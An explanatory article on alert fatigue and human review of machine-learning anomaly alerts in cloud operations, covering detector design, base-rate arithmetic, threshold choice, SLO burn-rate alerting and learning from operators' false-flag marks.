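# Alert fatigue and human review of machine-learning anomaly alerts in cloud operations

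## How a cloud anomaly becomes an alert on someone's screen

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows when people receive many alerts, especially false or repeated ones. It occurs in hospitals, railways and process plants, and at companies that run cloud platforms, the large shared computing systems behind other firms' websites, databases and applications. A cloud platform has thousands of hardware and software components, and each continuously produces measurements such as how long requests take, how many fail and how busy the processors are. This is too much data for people to watch, so operators use software that notifies an on-call engineer (the person on duty to receive alerts and act on them, often called a site reliability engineer) when something looks unusual. Some of that software now uses machine learning to determine what counts as unusual. Many of its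 notifications need no action, and an engineer who receives too many may stop reading them, mute the channel or switch the detector off.

### From a response time to a message

In this example, a web service's response times start to climb at two in the morning. The steps below follow the design that Islam, Pourmajidi and colleagues (2020) described for part of IBM's cloud in *Anomaly Detection in a Large-scale Cloud Platform*.

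Each time the service handles a request, it records the application's name, the request type, a status code that shows whether the request succeeded, and the response time in milliseconds. A single data centre sends thousands of these records every minute. The monitoring system filters them and groups them into five-minute intervals. For each interval, it computes summary figures such as the count, mean, maximum and standard deviation, separately for each component, request type and status code. Each interval becomes a long row of numbers.

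That row goes to a model that has learned from the latest 9,000 intervals. Thirty days contain 12 × 24 × 30 = 8,640 intervals of five minutes, so the model has seen about a month, enough to cover the daily and weekly rhythms of use. The model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. After training on mostly ordinary data it rebuilds ordinary rows well and unfamiliar rows badly. The gap between the actual row *x* and the rebuilt row *x̂*, averaged over its *n* numbers, is the reconstruction error:

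*e* = (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)²

On public test data, the raw error alone identified anomalies poorly. The detector therefore compares each new error with a moving window of recent ones, treats those as normally distributed, and computes how improbable the new error is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recent errors average 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and that the interval from 02:00 to 02:05 has an error of 0.018. That is four standard deviations above the mean, and in a normal distribution only about three values in 100,000 are higher. If the team has set its threshold (the improbability score above which the system sends an alert) at one in 1,000, this interval is well past it.

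Scoring takes less than 20 seconds, and producing the report on the anomaly takes another 20 to 120 seconds. By about 02:07, a message can appear in the team's channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, with a short summary and a link to graphs of the past 48 hours.

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's 2016 handbook for reliability engineers, sorts alerts by destination into tickets, email alerts and pages. A page goes to the on-call engineer's phone, day or night, whereas a chat message is easier to miss or leave until morning. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, from the same handbook, engineers typically have five minutes to respond to a page for user-facing services and thirty for less urgent systems.

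### Why an anomaly is not yet a fault

People often use "anomaly", "alert" and "incident" interchangeably. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a study of Huawei's cloud, defines an anomaly as a deviation from the system's normal state, an alert as a notification to on-call engineers about a specific anomaly, and an incident as any unplanned interruption or degradation of a service. In the example, the odd interval is the anomaly and the Slack message is the alert. Whether there is also an incident depends on what the service's users experience.

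A learned detector classifies behaviour as normal if it resembles the training data. As Islam and colleagues point out, an anomaly shows only that the behaviour was absent from the model's training data. Plenty of new behaviour is harmless. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, gives feature launches and ordinary shifts in traffic as events that a detector can easily mistake for failures. Cloud services also tolerate many problems in their lower layers. One machine can have problems while others take over its work, and customers notice nothing. Conversely, the model would classify a fault as normal if it had lasted through the whole training month.

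### Alerts that nobody needed

When an engineer opens an alert and finds nothing to do, the cause may be a detector error. In these errors, the metric is within its ordinary range, but the threshold is badly set or there is too little data. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes both causes in the automatic checks that Meta runs while releasing new code. Some thresholds were so tight that ordinary fluctuation crossed them, and other checks covered so few machines that the metric crossed its threshold at random.

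An alert can also come from a real but harmless change in the measurements. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a large internet company, where scheduled night-time restarts on one host set off a surge of alerts every day.

A real problem can also trigger an alert to someone who can't fix it. Meta's checks sometimes fired because an upstream or downstream service was unreliable, and the team that received the alarm couldn't repair that service.

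Detector errors and harmless anomalies both produce false alerts, which lower a detector's precision, the share of its alerts that point to a real problem. An alert about another team's fault does not lower precision, so a detector could have perfect precision and still wear out the people who receive its alerts. More data or a better threshold may fix detector errors, but no threshold can identify a restart as planned; for that, the system needs the maintenance calendar. Alerts about another team's fault should go to that team. Engineers' recorded verdicts do not always distinguish these cases. The IBM detector gives engineers four answers to choose from, which separate "Anomaly but no impact" from "Not an anomaly" but include none for a real problem that belongs to another team.

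### From fixed thresholds to learned ones

The older way to trigger an alert is a fixed rule, for instance that processor use has stayed above 80% for five minutes. Such rules take little computing power and anyone can understand them, but they don't adjust when normal values change. *Adaptive Two-Stage Online Learning for Service-Affecting Failure Detection in Mobile Core Networks* (2026) describes this problem in telephone networks, where traffic follows daily and weekly cycles and grows over the years. Suppose a rule sends an alert whenever traffic falls below 1,000 requests a minute. At four in the morning, 800 may be normal, and the rule raises a false alarm. At noon, when 10,000 is normal, traffic could fall by half without triggering an alert.

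Normal values also differ between components. Islam and colleagues note that 300 milliseconds is too slow for a simple call between programs but may be acceptable for a database query. Malesevic and Heiser, in *AI in SRE*, a 2026 article accompanying Google's white paper, report the same problem for cloud products whose customers run very different workloads. Teams can write a separate rule for every case, but someone has to maintain those rules. One system in the study by Yu and colleagues had 59,607 active rules, and the company often treated rules as valid indefinitely once they were written.

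A learned detector replaces the fixed limit with a prediction for the current moment and scores how far the measurement is from that prediction. The prediction accounts for the usual quiet at four in the morning. Meta often uses a simpler method to account for the daily swing. It compares machines that have received new code with machines that have not, at the same time of day, so the swing affects both groups alike.

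Opinion on learned alerting has shifted, including at Google. A 2016 chapter of its handbook, *Site Reliability Engineering*, advised against "magic" systems that try to learn thresholds, with a narrow exception for simple rules that catch sudden changes in user traffic. Malesevic and Heiser now describe adding learned anomaly detection to the company's traditional alerts, and the handbook has a completely rewritten second edition.

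Learned models have not ended the excess of alerts. A model produces a score, and a person still has to choose the score that triggers an alert. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (2026) tested a wide range of thresholds and found that low ones favour early detection, very high ones miss anomalies, and the number of false alarms depends on the threshold. *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) calls static thresholds risky even for learned scores, because the calibration behind them degrades over time.

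In *ClouDens* (2026), combining detectors that worked on different sets of measurements caught more anomalies but also gradually raised the volume of alerts. A learned baseline removes only the variation it can predict, so variation from product launches, migrations and unusual customers remains. Real faults are so rare among all the moments checked that even an accurate detector can send mostly false alerts.

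### What people mean by alert fatigue

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) describes alert fatigue as poorly understood and inconsistently measured. This is partly because people use the term for at least three things.

One problem is overload, when alerts require more work than engineers have time to do. Google's *Being On-Call* reports that analysis, repair and follow-up for one incident take six hours on average, so a twelve-hour shift has time for two. A third incident leaves work unfinished, even if the engineer is well rested and trusts the alerts.

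In learned disregard, by contrast, the engineer has time to read the alert but has seen enough false ones to think reading it is a waste. KL and colleagues consider a check that often fires for no reason worse than no check, because its owner learns to ignore it. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of studies on body-worn monitors, found the same pattern in hospitals, with staff ignoring alarms, including some that could signal a patient's decline, and in some cases disabling them on purpose.

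In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) contrasted cognitive overload, which they took to include the effort of sorting useful alerts from useless ones, with desensitization, in which the response weakens as the same alert recurs. The 112 primary-care clinicians they studied were less likely to accept reminders when they received more of them and more repeats, but newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over the months. The lack of decline counts against desensitization. The findings don't establish whether clinicians were overloaded or had learned to disregard reminders, because a repeated reminder both takes up time and gives the clinician a reason to skip the next one.

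The third meaning is ordinary tiredness from interrupted work and broken sleep. *The Cost of Inadequate Sleep among On-Call Workers in Australia* reports that 80% of 211 people regularly slept less than seven hours when on call, compared with 66% on workdays. *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners' Sleep* describes disturbed sleep even on nights without a call. Ziebertz, van Hooff and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship of On-Call Work with Fatigue*, surveyed 157 Dutch on-call workers, about a fifth of them specialists such as engineers and IT staff. Fatigue was associated with stress about not knowing whether a call would come, but not with the hours on call or the number of calls. The survey measured people only once, so tiredness may instead make uncertainty harder to bear. But if the stress does cause the fatigue, as the authors suggest, halving the number of pages will do little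 for an engineer who still expects that one could come on any night. Google prefers to split on-call duty between sites in different time zones so that nobody works nights.

Tiredness can in turn affect judgement. *Need for Sleep* (2018), an experiment with novice software developers, concluded that sleep loss can harm programming work that depends on attention. Reading an ambiguous graph at 02:07 probably depends on attention too.

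All three bear on adoption, which here means whether a team keeps a detector switched on, reads its alerts and acts on them. Benchmark scores don't measure any of these. A detector may run for years while posting every alert to a channel that the whole team has muted. At Meta, owners quickly demoted checks that fired too often, and some engineers were so burdened by false alarms that they filed the paperwork to delete a check.

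### Where a person stands in the process

People shape alerts well before the first one fires, when they decide what to measure, where to set the threshold and whom to notify. Yang and colleagues found that these decisions rest heavily on individual experience. Often, people simply keep the defaults. At Meta, most service owners never changed the default check that came with a new service.

When an alert arrives, an engineer judges it and may record a verdict. A verdict that the alert was false is called a false-flag mark, and the team can later use it to adjust the detector. In the setup Malesevic and Heiser describe, software groups the alerts, adds context and tries to resolve the problem before any engineer looks at them.

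After the judgement, a person may take the action, such as restarting a server or undoing a release, or only approve it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade Google's systems by how much they leave to people. At level 1, software monitors and investigates, and a person decides and acts. At level 2, software carries out the action once a person has approved it. At level 3, it needs no approval in well-defined situations. At level 4, it handles an entire incident, including changing the plan when the first remedy fails. Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to production alerts, works at level 2 for critical operations and at level 3 for minor incidents.

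People can last step in at the review stage, when they look back at past alerts, the alerts the system withheld, and what people did in response. Review is easy to neglect. Yu and colleagues report that engineers busy with live incidents had little opportunity to update the rules with what they had learned. Yet where software acts without approval, people exercise most of their remaining control by setting the rules and reviewing the results.

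Evidence on how people behave at these points comes from several kinds of sources, each with gaps that others have to fill. Probability theory lets us calculate how many false alerts a detector of a given accuracy will produce, but not what an engineer will do on receiving them. Laboratory experiments are the best guide to cause because they can change an alarm's reliability and hold everything else constant. However, their volunteers have no service to keep running and no risk of being woken by an alert at night. Alert logs capture real behaviour on a large scale, but they usually omit the reason for a dismissal and often don't record whether the dismissed alert mattered. Companies' reports on their own detectors, including their before-and-after figures, come from the right setting, but the people who built the system tend to write them. Interviews supply reasons, though from small groups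 and from memory. Periodic review can uncover a real problem that everyone dismissed, but only if someone reopens those alerts.

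## Why most alerts about rare faults are false

Suppose a team watches 1,000 series (a series is the stream of values from one measurement, such as one component's response time), and its detector tests each of them every five minutes. That makes 288 tests per series per day, and 288,000 in all. Suppose also that the detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so that one in 1,000 tests on a healthy series ends in an alert. The engineers then receive 288 false alerts a day. If two real faults occur that day and the detector catches each with a probability of 90%, they also receive an average of 1.8 true alerts. Precision is

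1.8 / (1.8 + 288) ≈ 0.6%

or one real fault in about 160 alerts.

The general form of this calculation is Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a fault, *F*, once an alert, *A*, has arrived:

P(*F* | *A*) = P(*F*) P(*A* | *F*) / [P(*F*) P(*A* | *F*) + P(not *F*) P(*A* | not *F*)]

P(*F*) is the base rate, here 2 in 288,000, or about seven in a million. P(*A* | *F*) is the recall and P(*A* | not *F*) the false-positive rate. Because the base rate is so low, precision depends much more on the false-positive rate than on recall. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 0.7%, while halving the false-positive rate would roughly double precision. For half of the alerts to be real, there could be only 1.8 false alerts a day, or about six per million tests. The detector would need a false-positive rate 160 times lower, with no loss of recall.

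Accuracy, the share of tests with a correct result, does not show that most alerts are false. The detector in the example is right in 99.9% of its tests, but a detector that never sent an alert would be right in 99.9993% of them.

The example treats each fault as a single test on a single series. Real faults usually last longer and disturb several series, which gives the detector more chances to catch them. False positives also bunch together. A harmless software release might shift 200 series at once, and grouping software could combine the 200 alerts into one message. Bunching doesn't change the average of 288 false positives, but it can reduce the number of interruptions when alerts are grouped.

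### The argument from computer security

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about intrusion-detection software. Axelsson's example is a small site whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day and suffer two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, the site would get 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of all alarms would be real.

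Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, which means that between one in 10 and one in 1,000 of their alarms would be real. A few systems came close to the requirement, but most detectors that looked for unusual behaviour, rather than known attacks, did not.

The requirement rests on Axelsson's guess that a security officer would tolerate up to about half of all alarms being false, and he considered even that generous. He relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships because nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection.

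The imbalance has persisted. The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites measurements from one large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. That is a far smaller share than in the cloud example above.

Axelsson expected the problem to worsen as computers got faster, because they would produce more records without a proportional increase in attacks. For a cloud operator, the effect depends on the kind of growth. If the platform doubles in size and has twice as many faults, precision stays the same, although each engineer may face twice as many alerts. If the team measures twice as many things about the same machines, or tests them twice as often, precision falls because there are more chances for false alerts but no more faults.

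Adding detectors has a similar effect. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a layered defence in which an alert from any layer counts, so each added layer raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Three independent detectors like the one in the example would together catch 99.9% of faults, but they would also send about 860 false alerts a day, and precision would drop to 0.2%.

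### How the threshold sets the number of alerts

The IBM detector decides when to alert with a formula from Ahmad and Purdy (2016), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics*. Every test produces a reconstruction error, and the detector keeps two running averages of it. The long-window mean, *μ*, covers the last *W* tests and comes with a standard deviation, *σ*. The short-window mean, *μ̃*, covers only the last few, *W′*. The anomaly likelihood is

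*L* = 1 − *Q*((*μ̃* − *μ*) / *σ*)

where *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The system sends an alert when *L* ≥ 1 − *ε*, and the team chooses *ε*.

In *Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Cloud Systems*, Islam, Rakha and colleagues (2024) used windows of 30 and 2 tests and a threshold of 0.9996, so *ε* was 0.0004. With five-minute tests, the detector alerts when the mean error of the last ten minutes is about 3.35 standard deviations above the mean of the last two and a half hours.

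In the example of the service that slows down at two in the morning, the first bad interval's error of 0.018 was four standard deviations above the recent average of 0.010. The short window averages that error with the normal interval before it, giving 0.014, which is only two standard deviations above the recent average, so no alert goes out. If the next interval is just as bad, the short-window mean reaches 0.018 and the alert goes out, five minutes later than it would have from a single interval. (This keeps *μ* and *σ* unchanged for simplicity.) Ahmad and Purdy wanted this behaviour. One of their cases is a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests over several servers, whose response time occasionally jumps for no important reason. An alert on every jump would be a nuisance, but a run of jumps is unusual.

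If errors really followed the normal distribution, each test on a healthy series would have a probability of at most about *ε* of raising a false alert. At IBM's setting, one series could then raise a false alert about every nine days, and 1,000 separately tested series could raise about 115 a day. Ahmad and Purdy recommend a much stricter *ε* of 0.00001, which would lower the limit for the 1,000 series to about three a day. If recall stayed at 90%, precision would be 38%, but a stricter threshold normally lowers recall somewhat.

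A threshold that rarely triggers on one series can trigger many times a day across a fleet. *Low Latency Anomaly Detection and Bayesian Network Prediction of Anomaly Likelihood* (2016) describes a similar cut-off of 0.00001 as roughly one detection every 100,000 minutes. At that rate, testing every minute produces about one detection every 69 days for a single series and about 14 a day for 1,000 series.

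In practice, a model can exceed this cap. The better of the two models that Islam and colleagues tested in 2024 made 26,488 tests over three months. At an *ε* of 0.0004, about 11 alerts would be expected from that many tests, but the model flagged 79 intervals. Of those, 71 fell outside the anomalies that the operations team had confirmed. One reason for the excess is that real errors are not independent draws from a normal distribution, and Ahmad and Purdy acknowledge that the normal assumption can fail. Another is that unusual events can be harmless. In mid-April, server errors rose to their highest level in the study for nearly two hours. The model flagged the rise, but it matched no known incident. Lowering *ε* is a poor way to prevent alerts about anomalies that large, because it would first remove alerts about real faults with weaker signs.

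Eight out of 79 is a precision of 10%, much better than the 0.6% in the opening example. The model combined 2,406 measurements into one test every five minutes, so it had 288 chances a day to raise a false alert instead of hundreds of thousands. Confirmed anomalies also covered almost 4% of the tested intervals, a far higher base rate than seven in a million. The higher precision came with low recall, as the model found only six of the 19 anomalies in the test period.

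A team can also set an alert threshold by starting from the number of false alarms people can tolerate. *Evidence of Absence* (2026), a study of warnings to drivers about hidden hazards, fixes the permitted false-positive rate and then looks for the threshold that catches the most hazards within it. Permitted rates of 1%, 2% and 5% produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of safe driving. The hazard-free recordings lasted only about six minutes, so the figure of 58 per hour comes from six alarms. The conversion is still useful because a driver can judge 58 alarms an hour much more easily than a rate of 1%.

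### The cost of a false alert and the cost of a miss

Choosing a threshold means trading false alerts against missed faults. Let *p* be the probability that a fault is present, given what the detector has measured. Let *C*_false be the cost of an alert with no fault behind it and *C*_miss the cost of silence during a fault, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. An alert then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, and silence has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_miss. The alert is the cheaper choice when

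(1 − *p*) × *C*_false < *p* × *C*_miss

Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives *C*_false < *p* × (*C*_false + *C*_miss), so the team should alert when

*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version that also accounts for the consequences of correct decisions. The rule explains why an alert that is probably false can still be worth sending. Elkan gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. If a missed fault is 99 times as bad as a false alert, the threshold for *p* is 1%. The benchmark that Islam and colleagues used in 2024 sets the penalty at 0.11 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss, or 2 for a miss in a variant for users who care more about misses. Ignoring the credit that the benchmark also gives for a hit, the thresholds are about 10% and 5%,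 respectively.

By the same reasoning, even the detector with 288 false alerts a day is worth having if missing a fault does more harm than 160 false alerts. The operator of a large service could easily believe this. But reviewing the false alerts at two minutes each would take more than nine and a half hours a day.

The rule also requires the probability of a fault, which an anomaly likelihood does not provide. A likelihood of 0.9996 means that such large errors are rare in ordinary operation. Reading it as a 99.96% chance of a fault is the mistake Axelsson described. Probabilities from supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, can also be misleading. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of faulty and healthy examples gives a new case a 99% chance of being faulty. Elkan proved a formula for correcting this probability when the true base rate is different. With two faults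 in 288,000 tests, the corrected probability is about 0.07%.

With enough labelled cases, a team can estimate the probability directly. In *Evidence of Absence*, a calibration step matches each range of scores to the share of recordings in that range that contained a hazard. Cloud teams seldom have many confirmed faults to calibrate with. *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Müller, 2025), a Microsoft paper, uses the same two costs to define what a detector should minimise, but lists choosing the threshold as an unsolved problem. In benchmarks, researchers often avoid this problem by using the correct answers to pick the best threshold, which is impossible with live data.

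### When people respond less as alerts increase

The cost rule assumes that someone reads every alert and that the three-hundredth false alert does no more harm than the first. Müller expects users to soon ignore any alerting feature with a high false-positive rate. If that is right, lowering the threshold can make the system flag more faults while users notice fewer of them, because they have stopped reading the alerts.

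A simple model illustrates this tradeoff. Suppose a detector raises *n* alerts a day and an engineer responds to each with probability exp(−*n*/*k*), where *k* is the engineer's tolerance for alerts. When *n* equals *k*, the engineer responds to 37% of alerts. The share of faults that lead to action is the detector's recall multiplied by the response probability. The table compares three thresholds for the same detector.

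| Threshold | Recall | Alerts a day | Faults acted on, *k* = 100 | Faults acted on, *k* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99% | 500 | 0.7% | 8% |
| Middle | 90% | 50 | 55% | 70% |
| Strict | 70% | 5 | 67% | 68% |

With *k* = 100, the strict threshold leads to action on the most faults, even though the detector misses three in ten at that setting. The strict and middle thresholds are equal at a *k* of about 179, and with *k* = 200 the middle one leads to action on slightly more faults. The loose threshold has the highest recall, but it does better than the middle one only when *k* exceeds about 4,700. An engineer with that *k* would still respond to 90% of alerts at 500 a day.

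The exponential curve and all the numbers in the table are invented for illustration. How response actually falls as alert volume rises has to be measured, and the result could change the ranking of the thresholds. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* instead gives its analyst a fixed capacity for reviewing alerts. If an engineer could read 50 alerts a day and picked them at random, they would act on 90% of faults at the middle threshold, 70% at the strict one and 10% at the loose one.

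The number of alerts may also be the wrong variable. Axelsson thought that low precision would teach a security officer to ignore alarms even when there were few enough to investigate them all. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler note in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that a rational person's willingness to act on an alert should depend on its precision. If so, 50 mostly true alerts would reduce that willingness less than five false ones, and exp(−*n*/*k*) would be the wrong model. Researchers have measured parts of the real relationship using laboratory experiments and hospital alert logs.

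The idea of judging the alarm and the person together predates all of these detectors. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed workplaces such as flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a human one. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, they showed that the pair may do better than the person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

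### Waiting for the anomaly to last

A team can raise precision without a better model by sending an alert only after two or more tests in a row flag an anomaly. If false positives were independent, a rate of one in 1,000 per test would become one in a million for two successive tests. The 288 false alerts a day would fall to about 0.3, and precision would rise to 86% if recall stayed the same.

False positives are rarely independent, because whatever disturbed a healthy series at 02:00 is often still there at 02:05. If 30% of false positives lasted into the next test (again an invented number), the team would receive 86 false alerts a day, and precision would be only 2%. Persistence therefore works badly against harmless changes that last, such as a launch or a migration, although it works well against brief random spikes.

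Each extra test delays the alert by five minutes, and a fault that ends before the last test goes unreported. Intermittent faults may never raise an alert. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter from its workbook for reliability engineers, gives the example of a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten. A rule that requires ten continuous minutes of errors never fires, because each recovery resets the timer. A long wait also delays alerts for severe faults as much as for mild ones, so under a one-hour rule, a total outage and an error rate of 0.2% both take an hour to raise an alert. Google advises against such rules for SLO alerts. The short-window mean in the anomaly-likelihood formula can raise an alert sooner, because a single large enough error can push the average over the threshold.

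### Alerting on the errors a service is allowed

The other method changes what the alert is about. Many teams set a service-level objective (SLO), a target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the share of requests that can fail while the service still meets its target. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the error rate the SLO allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days.

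A simple rule would alert whenever the error rate over ten minutes reached 0.1%. Google calculates that such a rule could fire 144 times a day, every day, while the service still met its target, because ten minutes at that rate use up only 0.02% of the budget. Its recommended rule pages an engineer when the burn rate over an hour exceeds 14.4. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so the share of the budget that this uses is

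14.4 × 1 / 720 = 2%

For a 99.9% target, a burn rate of 14.4 means that 1.44% of requests are failing, which would use up the whole budget in 50 hours.

Unlike a persistence rule, a burn-rate rule reacts faster to worse faults. In a total outage the burn rate is 1,000, and the hourly average passes 14.4 in under a minute. With 2% of requests failing, it takes about 43 minutes. Precision improves because the alert now depends on harm to users. A machine that behaves oddly while others take over its work uses no error budget, so it doesn't trigger an alert.

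A service that burns its budget at 14 times the permitted rate never triggers the one-hour rule, yet it uses up the budget in a little over two days. Google therefore adds a second page for a burn rate of 6 over six hours, which uses 5% of the budget, and a ticket for a burn rate of 1 over three days, which uses 10%. These rules catch slower faults but take longer to fire. Google also recommends adding a shorter window to each rule (five minutes for the one-hour rule) so that the alert stops soon after the errors do.

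The method works poorly for services with few users. If a service receives ten requests an hour, one failed request uses up 13.9% of the monthly budget and pages someone immediately. Google's remedies include sending artificial requests and combining several small services for monitoring, though combining them may hide the complete failure of one. Conversely, if the target is as loose as 90% success, the 2% rule can never fire, because even a total outage uses only 1.4% of the budget in an hour.

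Burn-rate alerts also give up early warning. A disk that is filling up or a memory leak uses no error budget until requests start to fail, but a learned detector may detect the change beforehand. Islam and colleagues reported that their first IBM detector could flag anomalies up to 20 minutes earlier than the previous monitoring tools. A team that pages only on burn rate loses that early warning unless it sends the earlier anomalies to a less disruptive channel, such as a ticket queue, that someone reads.

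## What a detector can learn when operators mark false flags

When engineers open an alert and find nothing wrong, they learn something that no threshold formula contains. They can record it by marking the alert as a false flag, usually with the press of a button. Software can then use the mark to mute the alert, move the threshold, train a filter or retrain the detector.

### Four uses of a mark

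The crudest way to use a false-flag mark is to mute alerts. When an engineer marks an alert about one server's response times as false, the software stops sending alerts for that series. The detector learns nothing from the mark, so the same harmless change on another server raises a new alert. The mute also hides any later fault in the first server's response times, and it stays in place after its original cause is gone unless someone set an expiry date.

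The software can instead count the false-flag marks and raise the threshold when there are too many. The change affects every series that shares the threshold and doesn't depend on which alerts were false, so fifty marks on planned restarts would raise it as much as fifty on random spikes. The team may not notice if the higher threshold also hides alerts about real faults. In *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), health data reviewers couldn't tell whether uninteresting alerts meant a calm day or a badly set threshold. Alerts tuned to users' expectations also often caught only the kinds of anomaly that reviewers already knew.

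Operators' marks can also train a second model that decides which of the first detector's alerts to pass on. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter at Google. One of its tasks is to find reverse shells, commands that give an outside attacker control of a computer. Deliberately loose rules cut about 250 billion log events a day to 70,000, and a learned model cuts those to about five. After the software merges duplicates, analysts receive roughly one ticket every two days. The software adds their verdicts to the training data, retrains the model daily, and then resets the threshold to match the number of tickets the team wants.

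The researchers compared this model with one they had trained only once, using a year of distinct commands from Google's logs. The model trained once flagged 43 attacks and 107 harmless commands, a precision of 29%. The retrained model flagged the same 43 attacks, ten more attacks, and 30 harmless commands, a precision of 64%. These counts omit any attack that both models missed.

Editing detection rules by hand is riskier than filtering their alerts. Momeni and colleagues give the example of an engineer who compares a false alarm with a real attack, finds two characters that occur only in the attack, and makes the rule require them. The change stops the false alarm, but it also stops alerts about attacks written without those characters. A filter leaves the first-stage detector unchanged, so the team can still inspect the withheld alerts, but the filter can't recover a fault that the detector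 never flagged.

The fourth use is to retrain the detector to treat the marked behaviour as normal. The detector in *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (Alamir and Dion, 2024) stores, among other things, the lowest and highest values each sensor reached in healthy operation. When an operator marks an alarm as normal, the detector adds the new data and widens those limits. Suppose a queue normally holds 10 to 50 requests, and an engineer wrongly marks an alert at 400 as false. The normal range becomes 10 to 400, so a later backlog of 300 falls inside it. Alamir and Dion also mention the option of using percentiles instead of the extremes, which would limit the effect of one wrong mark. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) describes a newer variant, in which false alarms can be added to a stored profile of normal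 behaviour that a language model consults when it investigates.

Retraining applies an operator's mark to more alerts than other uses of feedback do, whether the mark is right or wrong. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) notes that a feedback loop can reinforce its own mistakes if people mislabel the alerts they dismiss. An attacker could exploit this by repeating a harmless version of an action until analysts routinely dismiss it. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to pass analysts' verdicts back to detectors without creating blind spots of this kind.

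### Faults that nobody gets to judge

People can mark only the alerts they receive. A fault that raised no alert gets no mark, so the feedback is one-sided. Müller builds this into the definition of the problem. At each moment the detector either sends an alert or stays silent, and it learns the truth only if it sent one. Its task is to minimise the total cost

*R* = *C*_miss × (missed faults) + *C*_false × (false alerts)

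but operators' marks reveal only the second term.

Suppose a missed fault does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alert. The detector that watches 1,000 series, with 288 false alerts and an average of 0.2 missed faults a day, then causes 288 + 200 = 488 units of harm a day. A detector that never sent an alert would miss both daily faults and cause 2,000. But if we count only the false alerts that operators mark, the total is 288 for the first detector and zero for the silent one. A system that learned only from these marks could therefore improve its apparent record by sending no alerts.

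Müller compares this to a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine played. A gambler who always plays the current favourite may never discover a better one, so good strategies sometimes try the others. For a detector, that means occasionally sending a person a moment to review that it would not otherwise have flagged. Random checks are impractical at the example's base rate of two faults in 288,000 tests, because they would find an average of one fault per 144,000 checks. Checking moments that score just below the alert threshold is more promising, but it can't reveal a fault that the detector scores as completely ordinary.

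Users' complaints eventually expose some missed faults. For these cases, Alamir and Dion include a separate update that removes stored "normal" patterns closely resembling the fault. They consider this harder than learning from a false alarm, because narrowing the range of behaviour classified as normal can cause more false alarms.

### Active anomaly discovery

In active learning, the software chooses which examples a person should label. The best-known version for anomalies is Active Anomaly Discovery. Das, Wong and colleagues (2017) applied it to an isolation forest in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*. An isolation forest is a set of decision trees that split the data at random until each item is alone. Unusual items usually need fewer splits, so they end up closer to the top of a tree.

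A later version treats each of these final compartments as a small detector. A forest of 100 trees has about 4,000 to 7,000 of them, which together form an ensemble. If *zⱼ* is the score that compartment *j* gives an item and *wⱼ* is that compartment's weight, the item's total score is

*S* = Σ *wⱼzⱼ*

The method then runs as a loop:

1. Give all compartments equal weight and score every item.
2. Show the analyst the unlabelled item with the highest score.
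3. Record the answer, "anomaly" or "nominal" (ordinary).
4. Shift the weights to fit all the answers so far.
5. Score everything again and return to step 2 until the budget of questions runs out.

Step 4 uses a cut-off *q*, the score of the item at a chosen rank, such as 3% of the way down the list. A labelled anomaly whose score *S* is below *q* adds a penalty of *q* − *S*. A nominal item that scores above *q* adds a penalty of *S* − *q*. The software averages the penalties for anomalies and nominals separately, so that the many nominals don't outweigh the few anomalies, and searches for weights that make the total small. A further penalty keeps the weights close to their equal starting values. In the later version, this penalty weakens as answers accumulate.

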